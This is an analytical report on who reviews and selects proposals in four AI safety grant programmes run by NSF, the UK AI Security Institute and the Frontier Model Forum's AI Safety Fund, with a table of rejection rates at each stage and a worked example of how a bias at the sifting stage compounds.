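# Who reviews proposals in jointly funded AI safety grant programmes

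## What is a jointly funded AI safety programme, and who judges its proposals?

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing unintended harm. Some of it examines whether a system that reads medical scans or steers a car will still behave well in conditions its designers never tested. Much of the rest concerns alignment, which means building AI that does what people intend, without harmful side effects, and that people can still oversee and control. This paraphrases the definition in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the British government.

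A jointly funded programme is a grant competition funded by two or more independent bodies, such as a government agency, a charitable foundation or a company. One body runs the competition, and the others, its co-funders, contribute money or computing resources. In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF), a government agency that funds basic research, ran Safe Learning-Enabled Systems with two philanthropic partners, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. In Britain, AISI runs the Alignment Project, whose backers include other governments, foundations, venture investors and the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI.

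Governments, foundations and companies have different reasons to pool their funding. Governments gain resources that public grants rarely cover. When AISI launched its fund, Amazon's cloud computing business offered researchers up to £5 million in computing credits, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. A foundation can fund research through a national competition without having to set one up. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF to pass on to research projects, a quarter of the $20 million that NSF planned to spend. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that the company's own staff are best placed for work that needs the newest models and a great deal of computing, while outsiders are better placed to test assumptions that the company does not share. OpenAI also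 has a commercial interest, since the British government described distrust of AI as one of the largest barriers to its adoption.

### From submission to award

Suppose a university computer scientist asks a jointly funded AI safety programme for £400,000 to develop a test that detects when an AI model is concealing what it knows. Her proposal may go through five stages, though few programmes run all five in the same way.

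Administrators at the body that runs the programme first check whether the applicant's university is eligible for the money. A failed check ends the application, but the administrators do not judge the science. For the Alignment Project, they verified each organisation's legal registration and finances, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). Under NSF's call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), staff returned a proposal without review if it lacked any of four required sections, such as a safety plan. Co-funders can also affect who is eligible. Only some of the Alignment Project's backers would accept applications from for-profit companies, and NSF barred employees of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures from taking part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators.

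Next comes the sift, the first round of assessment, which produces a shortlist. For the Alignment Project, the computer scientist would have written an expression of interest, with at most 500 words on the problem, 500 on what she would deliver and 200 on the budget. AISI planned for its "Research Sponsors" to judge these on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capacity to deliver. The title "AISI Research Sponsor" suggests, but does not confirm, that they were the institute's own scientists.

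The sift deserves more attention than it usually gets, because most rejections came before the assessment panel read any applications. AISI received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. About 700 were therefore rejected at the eligibility check or the sift, and about 40 at all the later stages together. Many of the 700 were presumably weak enough for any judge to reject.

If she made the shortlist, she would then have spent three or four weeks improving the proposal with a Research Sponsor. The Research Sponsors had an odd combination of jobs, since they both judged the short applications and coached the shortlisted applicants. AISI kept an applicant's sponsor off the final panel to avoid what it called "advocacy bias". NSF's programme had no sift. It asked for neither a letter of intent nor a preliminary proposal, and it sent every full proposal that met its requirements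 out for review.

External review is what most people mean by "peer review". An external reviewer is a person outside the funding body who reads and scores proposals, usually alone and in writing. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the umbrella body for Britain's research councils, asks its reviewers to judge each application against the published criteria and generally not against other applications. At NSF, a programme officer picks the reviewers. Programme officers are employees of the funding body who manage competitions, usually choose the reviewers and often recommend awards. For Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, NSF told applicants to expect three to ten external reviewers. The computer scientist could have suggested reviewers or asked NSF not to send her proposal to a particular person, but the programme officer could have ignored both requests.

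McKenzie (2026), in *FYI science policy briefs*, reported that NSF had since cut its agency-wide minimum from three outside reviewers to two, and that in some cases one of the two may be internal. Guidance circulated by the University of Utah limits that exception to rare circumstances. With so few reviewers, the programme officer's choice of each one matters more. External reviewers only advise, and they have no further role after submitting a rating and a written argument for it.

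The assessment panel compares and ranks the shortlisted proposals. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), part of UKRI, described a typical panel in *Role of panel meetings in peer review*. It has about ten academics and industrialists, roughly 30% of whom have served on earlier panels. Three members introduce each proposal, two focusing on its quality and one on its national importance, and each grades it from 1 to 10. The whole panel then agrees a ranked list and marks the point below which it thinks no proposal deserves funding. Members weigh the external reviews and the applicant's reply rather than reviewing the proposals afresh.

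Some panels have no outside reviews to weigh. According to UKRI's *How we make decisions*, competitions on a topic that UKRI has chosen now mostly go straight to an "assessment panel", whose members read and score the applications themselves. UKRI calls the other kind a "moderating panel". In the EPSRC design, the panel works from the opinions of perhaps several outside reviewers, so a like-minded panel would at least have to address their views. An assessment panel has only its own members' opinions to consider. NSF has moved in the opposite direction. It made panels optional in December 2025, according to *National Science Board Releases Anticipated Merit Review Report* from COSSA, an association of social science organisations.

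Final selection is the decision on which proposals get funded, made after the panel has advised. Until then, even a top-ranked proposal has no funding. At NSF, the programme officer considers the reviews and makes a recommendation, a division director acts on it, and a grants officer commits the funds. For the Alignment Project, AISI said in advance that a panel independent of the Research Sponsors would make recommendations and that a "Selection Board Panel" would decide. The panel that made recommendations may not have been independent of AISI itself. After the round, AISI wrote of "expert reviewers and a moderation board", and it is unclear which of the two bodies that board was.

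Funders differ on how much freedom to give the person who selects projects after review. At UKRI, its own staff and even a co-funder's staff may score proposals, but other UKRI staff must take the final decision. At ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, reviewers work at arm's length from the Programme Director, who then recommends a set of projects based on how they fit together and on the programme's goals. *National Science Foundation Merit Review For a Changing Landscape* (2025), from the National Science Board, which oversees NSF, urged the agency to give its programme directors as much power as possible over decisions and the mix of projects. Where a director has that latitude, a ranked list is only a starting point, and knowing who sat on the panel tells an outsider less about why a given proposal won.

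### Who the reviewers are

The people who score proposals come mainly from four groups. Funders ask agency staff for their knowledge of the programme's aims and past grants. Academics know the methods and the earlier literature, so they can tell whether a proposed proof or experiment could work. Company researchers know how firms build and test current models, much of which is never published in journals. People from philanthropic networks (foundation staff, their advisers and their grantees) often know the small non-profits that do a good deal of AI safety work outside universities.

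One person can belong to several of these groups. Yoshua Bengio, one of the Alignment Project's named advisers, is a professor at the Université de Montréal and also founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the project's first 60 grants. He is therefore both an academic and the founder of an applicant organisation.

### Four roles that look alike

His case also shows why it matters to ask exactly what a named person did. Four roles in these programmes are easy to confuse: setting the call's topic, advising on the programme's direction, scoring proposals and making the final decision. A person can hold any one of these roles without the others.

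Whoever sets a programme's topic determines which proposals reach reviewers. NSF excluded research on securing AI systems against adversaries, while AISI accepted security projects if they bore on AI safety and security risks. A proposal on hostile attacks could therefore be reviewed at AISI but ineligible at NSF, regardless of its quality. Co-funders may well help set the topic. NSF described its programme as building on the "joint goals" of the agency and its two philanthropic partners, which suggests but does not prove that the partners helped shape the call. Once proposals arrived, the partners could only observe the review. They could see the proposals, and the reviews with names removed, but NSF made the awards.

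Expert advisers are named people who guide a programme's direction and may or may not see proposals. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists seven for the Alignment Project, including a researcher at Google DeepMind and the head of Redwood Research. It describes their job as guiding the project's "direction and research focus", and does not mention scoring. Yet the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, published in February 2026, says the project "is led by" this advisory board. Seven months earlier, the government had said that AISI led it. Someone who read only the later press release could easily mistake the advisers for the judges. The published material shows that Bengio advised the programme and that his organisation won a grant, but not that he read or scored any proposals. AISI undertook to consider conflicts of interest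 from the sift onwards.

At NSF, external reviewers score proposals but never make the funding decision, and the division director who acts on the recommendation may not have scored any.

A co-funder can hold almost any of these positions, so its role is the hardest to pin down. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed each member of the coalition to review and score applications by its own criteria. OpenAI, which joined after experts had reviewed the first round's proposals, stated that its $7.5 million would not influence the selection process and would only let the fund support more of the projects already vetted. These statements are compatible, because OpenAI's covers only OpenAI and the guidance does not record which members scored applications. Even a co-funder that scores nothing affects the outcome, since its money lets the fund support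 projects further down the list that would otherwise have got nothing, although it does not choose them.

### The question

People in all four groups tend to come to a programme officer's attention because somebody already knows them. A tie is a documented link between a reviewer and a funder or an applicant, such as a job, a grant, a board seat or a jointly written paper. A funder network is everyone connected to a funder by such ties. If funders look for reviewers mostly inside their own networks, do those reviewers pass on the funders' priorities when they score, and could an outsider tell if they did?

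The composition of a review panel is the share of its members who belong to each sector, discipline or network. It is best judged against the reviewer pool, which is everyone who could have been asked to review. Suppose four members of a ten-person panel are company researchers. If company researchers also make up 40% of the pool, the panel mirrors it, but if they make up only 10%, someone or something favoured them. Funders seldom publish a list of the people they might have invited.

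Outsiders often can't tell who reviewed a proposal. NSF removes reviewers' names from the reviews it sends to applicants. UKRI commits to publishing the names of its panellists but not, normally, those of the reviewers of a given application. The list of winners is visible, but it is poor evidence of whether the reviewers were independent. A funder that wants more research on concealment in AI models can write that into the call, and projects on that topic will then do well even with reviewers who have never heard of the funder. Both a panel the funder controls and an independent panel that faithfully applied the published criteria would be expected to pick winners that match the funder's priorities.

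## Who reviewed proposals in the programmes run so far?

Funders rarely name who scored a given proposal, but they usually publish rules on what kind of person reads proposals at each stage, and sometimes they publish how many applications got through. For four AI safety competitions, these records are detailed enough to follow a proposal most of the way from submission to award. Most of the rules were written before the applications arrived, so they show only what the funder planned. In only two of the four competitions, both British, the funder later described what happened at each stage, with numbers.

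### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

NSF issued one call with two deadlines, in May 2023 and January 2024, and planned to spend $10 million on each round. A $5 million grant recommended by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) went towards this funding. Because the programme did not screen shorter applications first, every team submitted a full proposal, with a project description of up to 15 pages, and reviewers received all of it.

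NSF left open whether those reviewers would write separate opinions, meet as a panel or do both, so some proposals may never have gone before a panel. The reviewers applied NSF's two standing criteria, intellectual merit (whether the work would advance knowledge) and broader impacts (whether it would benefit society). They also applied four criteria that NSF wrote for this programme, which covered the system's learning components, why its safety mattered, the plan for establishing that it was safe, and the plan for checking the result in simulation or on a working system. Judging such plans takes technical training, so the reviewers were presumably people who work on machine learning, control engineering or the mathematical verification of software. The contacts listed in the call are four NSF programme directors from three divisions of the computing directorate, who probably picked the reviewers.

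Although they had no vote, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could see the proposals, the anonymised reviews and the panel summaries, which record each panel's conclusions. They could read the proposals that failed and learn what specialists thought was wrong with them, which would help any foundation that makes its own grants in the field. NSF also agreed to share information from the funded projects' annual and final reports.

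NSF wrote that the partners would "only observe the review process", which could mean reading the paperwork afterwards or sitting in on panel meetings. An observer at a meeting would know who the panellists were, even if NSF later removed names from the reviews, and panellists might choose their words differently if they knew a funder was listening. Under either meaning, the partners had little chance to use what they learned within the programme itself, because NSF had set the criteria for both rounds in one call before anybody submitted a proposal.

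NSF then announced a first set of 11 projects sharing $10.9 million, two more projects than it had expected to fund in a year. All 11 awards went to universities or their research institutes, although non-profit laboratories could also apply. This is weak evidence that the philanthropic partners did not steer the awards, since many of the AI safety groups that philanthropists know best are small non-profits. NSF did not say in the announcement how many proposals it had received, or from whom, so it may be that no such group applied.

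### The Systemic AI Safety Grants

AISI's first large grant competition, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, used far more outside reviewers. It funded research on protecting hospitals, financial markets, transport and other parts of society as they adopt AI, with up to £200,000 for each project.

This competition may not have been jointly funded. *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, a set of answers for applicants that AISI issued under its former name, the AI Safety Institute, describes the competition as a partnership with EPSRC and Innovate UK, the part of UKRI that supports business innovation. But those two bodies were to administer the peer review and the awards "on behalf of AISI", and AISI did not describe them as adding money of their own, so they seem to have been contractors rather than co-funders. The competition is still a useful comparison because the same institute ran the Alignment Project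 soon afterwards and chose quite different people to sift the proposals.

More than 150 external reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82, according to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*. Under the published rules, all of them came from outside both AISI and UKRI. Outside reviewers suited one of AISI's stated goals, which was to fund groups it knew little about or had underestimated, because its own scientists were poorly placed to judge whom they had overlooked.

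If three people read each application (AISI did not give the real figure), the 150 reviewers would have had about six each, too few for any one of them to do much to shape the shortlist. Preferences that most of them shared could still have shaped it, and 150 people from the same few disciplines would agree about a lot.

AISI also reserved the right to use partial randomisation at the sift. Usually this means the funder passes the applications that reviewers clearly like, rejects those they clearly dislike, and draws lots among the rest. Reviewers then don't decide the closest cases, where a mild preference for familiar work would do the most damage. It is unclear whether EPSRC held a draw. When AISI announced the results, it credited the shortlist to the reviewers and did not mention a draw.

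The 82 proposals that passed the sift then had to include a detailed budget and information about partners, so the assessment panel had more evidence than the sift reviewers. The panel's chair was Siân John, chief technology officer of the cybersecurity company NCC Group, whom AISI also described as an EPSRC member. AISI's announcement called the panel external but did not name the other panellists. Having a company executive as chair does not mean that industry dominated the panel.

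AISI made the final selection "based on the expert assessment panel's recommendations and in line with the programme's objectives", and chose 20 of the 82 proposals. It did not publish how many the panel recommended, so it is unclear how much power AISI had over the outcome. If the panel recommended 20, AISI's choice was close to a formality. If it recommended 50, AISI picked the winners from a list of acceptable proposals, and knowing every panellist's name would explain rather little about why a particular project won.

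### The Alignment Project

For the Alignment Project, which opened in July 2025, AISI did not send the short applications to outside reviewers. Its Research Sponsors judged them.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has not explained the change, but its timetable may be one reason. In its guidance for applicants, AISI set the deadline at 10 September 2025 and promised results from the sift by 17 September. The 800 or so applications, at up to 1,200 words each, could have come to nearly a million words to read in a week. Recruiting 150 outsiders, checking them for conflicts of interest and collecting their scores would have taken more than a week. AISI later called the level of interest "extraordinary", so it had probably planned for fewer applications, and it may have missed its date for the results.

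The Research Sponsors were most likely all or mostly AISI staff, though AISI has not confirmed this in any of these documents. Their title hints at it, and when AISI announced the winners, it wrote that shortlisted applicants had worked with "our team". The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, the fund's own website, also offers projects support from "AISI's Alignment team". However, the guidance promised successful applicants help from expert researchers "drawn from our network of AI alignment experts and domain specialists", and a network may include people whom AISI does not employ. That promise concerned help after an award, but the sponsors were to stay in touch with projects then too, so it may have covered them.

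AISI's method of assessment gave each sponsor more power than a simple score would have, because an application had to pass all five criteria. High originality could not make up for doubtful relevance, as it can when marks are added up. Relevance meant fitting the project's objectives, and AISI particularly welcomed proposals that matched its published research priorities. The application form also required applicants to choose the priority area closest to their work. An economist with an unusual idea about AI therefore had to fit it into one of AISI's priority areas, and then persuade a sponsor, probably an AISI researcher, that it belonged there.

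One of the funded projects, led by the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, applies the economics of rules and incentives to the control of AI systems. AISI said that the winners also worked in mathematics, learning theory and cognitive science, so the sponsors were willing to approve work from other disciplines. Nobody outside AISI can say how often they approved such work, because AISI did not publish a breakdown of rejected applications.

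As coaches, the sponsors also influenced the applications that later judges read, and they made a final check that each one met the Alignment Project's standards before the applicant submitted it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) promised a panel independent of the sponsors, but worded this promise in two ways. In AISI's answers to applicants, the panel was to be independent of "the Research Sponsors", which would exclude all of them. In the guidance, it was to be independent of "assigned Research Sponsors", which would allow a sponsor to judge proposals that a colleague had coached.

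When the UK AI Security Institute announced the 60 winners, it did not name the expert reviewers or moderation board members who had assessed the full proposals. It has been more willing to name its advisers, such as Andrea Lincoln, whose appointment Boston University reported in *Andrea Lincoln Appointed to Expert Advisory Board* (2025).

Co-funders had much wider rights here than in the American programme. Applicants had to give the coalition whatever information it needed to check their organisations, and both AISI and its partners could remove an application that failed. Each funder could review and score applications by its own criteria. The grant agreement was to be between the winner's institution and "the funder(s)", so a co-funder could apparently sign a grant in its own name. These rules suggest that each co-funder could decide what to do with its own money. It is unclear whether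 a low score from, say, Anthropic could block a project that AISI wanted to fund, or would only lead Anthropic to spend its money elsewhere. The second reading seems more natural, since AISI led the programme and was to notify applicants of the decisions.

If any co-funder influenced the scores, it was most likely one of the nine that backed the fund from its launch. These included Schmidt Sciences (a philanthropy), Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic, UKRI and CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. Six more, including OpenAI and Microsoft, joined in the same announcement that named the winners. The other five, like OpenAI, probably joined after the expert review, though AISI did not say so.

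Only one round has been run, so there is only one case of the sift by Research Sponsors to study. When AISI announced the winners, it said applications for the next round would open in summer 2026. By August 2026, according to the project's website, applications were closed and AISI was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to run other academic grant programmes.

### The AI Safety Fund

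The fourth programme, the AI Safety Fund, has no government money. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, announced the fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million. The contributors were the four companies, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Eric Schmidt (the former head of Google) and Jaan Tallinn (a co-founder of Skype).

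The companies planned for the Meridian Institute, an American non-profit, to administer the AI Safety Fund with the support of an advisory committee. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, the committee would consist of independent external experts, experts from AI companies and people with experience of grant-making. None of the other three funders announced the intended mix of sectors so plainly in advance. But the Forum did not say how many seats each group would get or whether the committee would read proposals.

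The two organisations' accounts of the fund's governance differ slightly. The Forum wrote that it would set up an advisory board to guide the Forum's own strategy. A day later, the Meridian Institute's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023) used nearly the same words but described it as the fund's board. Meridian may have adapted the sentence carelessly, but it is worth checking which body any listed "advisory board" members advised before treating them as the fund's reviewers. Meridian also said that it would draw on the technical and operational expertise of the Forum's member companies, but did not specify whether that included their opinions on proposals.

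The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* calls the recipients of the first grants, in April 2024, "solicited grantees", meaning that they were approached rather than chosen through an open competition. In such a round, the most important judgement comes before any proposal exists, when someone decides whom to approach. That decision narrows the field as a sift would, but leaves no rejected applications to count. The Forum did not say who made it, and mentioned the advisory committee only as a source of guidance on sharing the results of funded work.

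Open calls followed that winter. The AI Safety Fund's *Cybersecurity AI Research* (2024) listed eight criteria that "grant evaluators" would use to judge applications, including impact, feasibility, equity and open access. One of the eight, "peer review", refers to the applicant's plan for getting feedback from other researchers, not to how the fund chose its winners. The evaluators also looked at each team's track record, and the fund suggested that applicants without one could help their case by naming experienced advisers. A reviewer from the same small field as those advisers will find their names more reassuring than an outsider would.

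The call's only clue about the evaluators is a running header on its later pages that seems to belong to a different document. The header is dated May 2024 and reads "Draft AISF Terms of Reference", then "Technical Revie", which is cut off. Meridian was probably drafting terms for a technical review, or for technical reviewers, the month after it announced the first grants. If so, the people who scored proposals may have been separate from the advisory committee, but the header is weak evidence and doesn't name any reviewers.

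Meridian also told applicants that the fund was "independent of its funders" and that no one would be denied a grant for holding critical views of them. It repeated this assurance a month later in the AI Safety Fund's *AI Agent Verification and Evaluation* (2024). The promise matters more here than elsewhere because grantees test the products of companies that pay for the fund. While Meridian ran the competition, it served as a separate intermediary between those companies and the applicants.

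That arrangement ended midway through the round. Proposals were due on 20 January 2025 for cybersecurity and on 31 January for AI agents. On 12 May, the Meridian Institute (2025) announced that it was closing because of a financial crisis, though the Forum dates the announcement to June. The Forum has managed the fund directly since then (Frontier Model Forum, *AI Safety Fund*), and it announced the winners on 11 December. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that 11 grantees, including Apollo Research, FAR.AI and the California Institute of Technology, were selected from over 100 proposals and awarded more than $5 million in total.

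The Forum described the procedure for choosing the winners as "a rigorous review process" and did not say who carried it out. Meridian had more than three months between the last of these deadlines and its closing announcement, enough time for its evaluators to finish scoring. The Forum then had about seven months in which it could have accepted their ranking, changed it or started again. None of this shows that company employees picked the winners, but the assurance of independence dates from when Meridian ran the fund, and the Forum, the paying companies' association, now runs it. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly defined projects aimed at "urgent bottlenecks", so whoever decides what counts as a bottleneck will narrow the field before any reviewer sees a proposal.

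### Where the rejections happened

Two competitions have stage-by-stage figures, and in both, the early stages rejected most of the applications. At the Alignment Project, the eligibility check and the sift removed about 87% of applications, and the later stages removed about 41% of the shortlist. At the Systemic AI Safety Grants, the external reviewers rejected about 73%, and the panel and AISI together then rejected about 76% of the rest. The AI Safety Fund rejected roughly 89% of its open-call proposals, but the Forum gave no intermediate figure, so outsiders can't tell how many were rejected at each stage.

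Reviewers who reject a large share of proposals can influence the result more than reviewers who reject a small share, even when both have the same bias. Suppose that half of the Alignment Project's 800 applications were on topics familiar to the judges, half were on unfamiliar topics, and the two halves were equally good. Suppose also that the scores at each stage form a bell curve, and that biased judges unknowingly add 0.3 of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores spread) to familiar topics. If the standard deviation on a ten-point scale were two points, this bonus would be 0.6 of a point.

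If only the sifters have this bias, they shortlist about 63 familiar proposals and 38 unfamiliar ones. An even-handed panel that funds 60 of the 101 then picks about 37 familiar and 23 unfamiliar. If only the panel is biased, the shortlist splits evenly and the panel funds about 33 familiar and 27 unfamiliar. The same small bonus creates a gap of 14 funded projects when applied at the sift, but only 6 when applied by the panel. Few applications score high enough to pass a harsh cut, and a small bonus makes a large proportional difference to how many do.

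If a shortlist of 101 were split evenly between familiar and unfamiliar proposals, a panel with money for 60 that wanted to fund only familiar ones would run out of them after about 50 and have to fund some of the others. Sifters with the same aim could have filled all 101 places with familiar proposals, leaving the panel nothing else to choose from.

This calculation uses a made-up bias, and no one has measured a real one among the Research Sponsors. It also assumes that the two halves were equally good, but real applications vary enormously. If 600 of the 800 were hopeless, any competent judge would have rejected them, and the sponsors' preferences could have mattered only among the remaining 200. The sift also does not always matter more than the other stage. In the Systemic AI Safety Grants, the two cuts were about equally harsh, so on the same assumptions a given bias would have done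 about as much damage at either stage.

The Alignment Project's final stage rejected only two-fifths of the shortlist, perhaps partly because the fund grew from about £15 million at launch to £27 million when AISI announced the winners. AISI's website says that it awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, an average of roughly £450,000. At that average, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects, and the judges would have had to reject two-thirds of the shortlist. The estimate is rough, since some of the support may have been computing credits and AISI might have made smaller grants instead. Still, the late co-funders probably gave the sift more influence over who won by improving shortlisted proposals' chances.

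The short applications are another reason to look closely at the sift. A judge with 1,200 words and a list of five earlier publications knows much less about a project than one with a full proposal, and people with little evidence tend to rely on what they already know about the topic or the applicant. Outside reviewers do this too, but AISI's two competitions relied on different people's prior knowledge. One used 150 outsiders, and the other used a group who probably worked for the funder and whose research priorities the applicants had to match.

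The table marks what is inferred. Each percentage is the share of the proposals entering a stage that did not survive it.

| | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Systemic AI Safety Grants | Alignment Project | AI Safety Fund (open calls) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run by | NSF | EPSRC and Innovate UK, for AISI | AISI | Meridian Institute, then the Frontier Model Forum |
| Money | $20m planned, including Open Philanthropy's $5m | Up to £200,000 a project, from AISI; no co-funder identified | £15m at launch, £27m by the awards | Over $10m for the whole fund, from companies and philanthropies |
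| Who sifted | No sift | 150+ external reviewers | Research Sponsors, probably AISI staff (inferred) | Not disclosed |
| Who scored full proposals | External reviewers, panels or both | External panel chaired by Siân John | Expert reviewers and a moderation board, not named | "Grant evaluators", not named |
| Who decided | NSF | AISI, on the panel's recommendations | A Selection Board, as planned | Not disclosed |
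| What co-funders could see or do | See proposals, unattributed reviews and panel summaries; no vote | Not applicable | Check applicants, and review and score by their own criteria | Advise through company experts on a planned committee; any part in scoring unknown |
| Applications, shortlist, awards | Applications not given; 11 awards in the first announcement | 300+, 82, 20 | 800+, 101, 60 | 100+, no shortlist given, 11 |
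| Rejected at the sift | No sift | About 73% | About 87% | Unknown |
| Rejected after the sift | Unknown | About 76% | About 41% | Unknown (about 89% overall) |

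## How are reviewers found, and who is ruled out?

Funders decide whom to approach as reviewers and whom to exclude before anyone reads a proposal. They write rules for the exclusions but leave most of the approaching to their staff, so outsiders know much less about how reviewers are found.

### The programme officer's search and the applicant's suggestions

NSF did not explain in its call for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems how programme officers would search for reviewers. The easiest people for them to find are those who have sat on earlier panels, held NSF grants or written papers that the proposals cite. An officer can easily find a specialist in verifying aircraft software this way, since the specialist may have published for decades, but will struggle to find a researcher at a two-year-old non-profit who posts her results on a blog, unless the officer happens to know her.

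A tight timetable probably narrows the search further. For the Fundamental AI Lab, a British competition worth about £40 million, EPSRC had two weeks between the closing date and the interview panel, according to UKRI's *Equality Impact Assessment Form*. EPSRC let panellists join remotely so that travel would not limit its choice. The form's only target for the panel's make-up was 30% for the under-represented gender. An equality assessment would not normally include a target for academics or company researchers, so the absence of one is weak evidence that EPSRC had none.

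Applicants can suggest reviewers, though an NSF officer is free to ignore the suggestions. They tend to name people they know, who may be kinder than strangers, but their suggestions can also fill gaps in the officer's knowledge. For example, an economist who wants to study penalties for hiding AI risks may know who can check her model when an officer trained in software verification does not.

Applicants' requests to exclude a reviewer are more worrying in a small field. Suppose twenty applicants who use the same method all ask NSF to exclude the same outspoken critic. If the programme officer agrees each time, the person who best understands the method's weaknesses will review none of their proposals, even though everyone followed the rules.

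### Standing colleges and open calls

Britain's research councils also keep peer review colleges, which are standing lists of people who have agreed to review. Staff pick reviewers from these lists for each competition. Colleges therefore tend to reach people who already know the research council system, probably mostly academics.

They are a poor fit for a new subject. The UK Metascience Unit, a government team that runs experiments on how Britain funds research, set up fellowships for early-career researchers to study how AI is changing science. UKRI (2025) explained in the fellowship rules that the area "lacks a deep pool of established figures" who could review. AI safety is a larger field but also young, so its funders presumably have a milder form of the same problem.

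The funders of the Systemic AI Safety Grants advertised for reviewers. UKRI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants Programme* (2024) was a public survey, open from 15 October to 25 November 2024, for anyone interested in reviewing. UKRI addressed it to the research community, industry, the "innovation community", charities and other non-profits, peer review colleges and a general "community" category. Volunteers had to be free between 28 November and 5 December, and UKRI expected the work to take about three hours.

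Here experts could volunteer to review even if staff had never heard of them, though staff could still turn them down. At NSF, such experts depend on an officer finding them or an applicant naming them. The small workload of three hours presumably helped to attract the 150 or more reviewers, but if each read about six applications, as the earlier estimate assumed, it allowed only half an hour per application.

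An open call recruits only people who see it and are free at the right time. UKRI ran the survey on its own website, where people who already followed UKRI were most likely to find it, and listed the colleges among its audiences. AISI reported the number of reviewers, but not how many belonged to each audience or came through the survey. The 150 may have been mostly newcomers or mostly people UKRI had used for years.

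### Referrals and co-funders' invitations

Some reviewers are found through referrals. A programme officer who is short of names asks an adviser or an earlier grantee for suggestions, or an expert who is too busy to review recommends a colleague. The officer still makes the formal choice, but she usually accepts the suggestions because she has few names of her own. Referral is quick and can turn up able people who have published little, but it mostly reaches the co-authors, former students and friends of people the funder already knows.

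Such conversations rarely leave a public record, so it is an inference that these programmes use referrals. AISI evidently keeps a network of experts, since it promised their help to the Alignment Project's winners, but it may never have asked them to suggest reviewers.

A co-funder can also supply its own reviewers. If Anthropic, for example, used its right to score Alignment Project applications, it presumably picked an employee or adviser to do so. This route is the most likely to bring in reviewers with ties to a funder, because the funder chooses them. It may also be the quickest way to find someone who has worked on an unreleased model. NSF ruled this out when it limited its philanthropic partners to observing.

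### Applicants as reviewers

In distributed peer review, staff have almost no say in who reviews, because everyone who applies must also review a batch of other people's applications to the same competition. *Evaluating Distributed Peer Review at the Volkswagen Foundation* notes that funders have turned to it partly because finding reviewers in time has become harder.

UKRI chose distributed peer review for an AI competition in 2026. Under UKRI's *Transformative Sustainable AI Technologies Distributed Peer Review* (2026), each team nominates up to two members as reviewers and has four weeks to review between six and ten applications. If they miss the deadline without a good excuse, UKRI rejects their own application. The UK government uses a lighter version, with up to five reviews each, to allocate time on its public AI computers, according to its *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer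 guidance*.

The reviewers are drawn from the applicants. For the fellowships, UKRI announced that it would not filter reviewers by expertise, and the pool would have whatever expertise the applicants had. In the 2026 competition, applicants who fail the eligibility check do not review, so the eligibility rules also determine who can review. A programme closed to for-profit companies would have few company researchers among its reviewers, however much they know about current models. A funder's contacts matter less under this system, but they still affect who reviews, because people who hear about a call through them are more likely to apply.

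Applicants who review proposals may mark down their rivals. To prevent this, UKRI divides the applications into two pools, and the applicants in each pool review only the other pool's proposals. UKRI argues that a reviewer's scores then can't affect the ranking of her own application, but this is true only if it ranks the two pools separately. In a merged list, giving a low score to a proposal in the other pool would still help her slightly. In its 2025 rules, UKRI refers to "the final ranking" without specifying whether the pools are merged. It also prevents pairs of applicants from reviewing each other, and it appoints moderators who can recommend discarding unjustified reviews.

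*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) describes a different safeguard, which NSF tried in a 2013 pilot on sensor research. Each lead applicant ranked seven other proposals, and applicants whose rankings agreed with the overall result could have their own proposal moved up by as many as two places. This discourages sabotage, but it also rewards applicants for guessing what others will think, so someone who sees merit in an unpopular idea has a reason to rank it low.

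Staff keep some influence even here. For the fellowships, UKRI reserved the right to balance the winners across disciplines.

### What counts as a conflict

A conflict of interest is a tie that could bias a reviewer for or against a proposal. Funders usually treat a job at the applicant's university, a recent joint paper, a close personal relationship or a financial stake as a conflict. Rivalry can be as damaging, but it is harder to spot.

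NSF required every team to list all its members and their organisations, including unpaid collaborators, postdoctoral researchers and anyone on the project's advisory committee. NSF staff used the lists to check for conflicts when choosing reviewers. Lists this broad can rule out many people, because a researcher who advises five teams has a tie to five proposals.

In UKRI's distributed reviews, staff and software avoid obvious conflicts of interest when matching reviewers to applications, and never send an application to a reviewer at an applicant's institution. The reviewer then receives a summary and the applicants' names, and can declare a conflict, in which case UKRI will probably give her a different application. Under the computing guidance, a reviewer who discovers a conflict only after reading the whole proposal can still send it back.

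UKRI asks reviewers to declare only those ties that leave them "not in a position to express an objective opinion", and it forbids them to use conflicts to reduce their workload. This is understandable, since someone else has to do every review that a conflicted person drops. But people are poor judges of their own objectivity. A reviewer who believes she can be fair to her former supervisor need not declare the tie, and if the supervisor works at another university, the matching software may not catch it.

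In the Alignment Project, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) matched proposals by subject with Research Sponsors, who coached the applicants. This created a tie between sponsors and applicants. AISI did not let sponsors tell applicants the result, and it excluded each applicant's sponsor from the final panel. The exclusion was sensible, but it may have removed the person at the institute who best understood the work.

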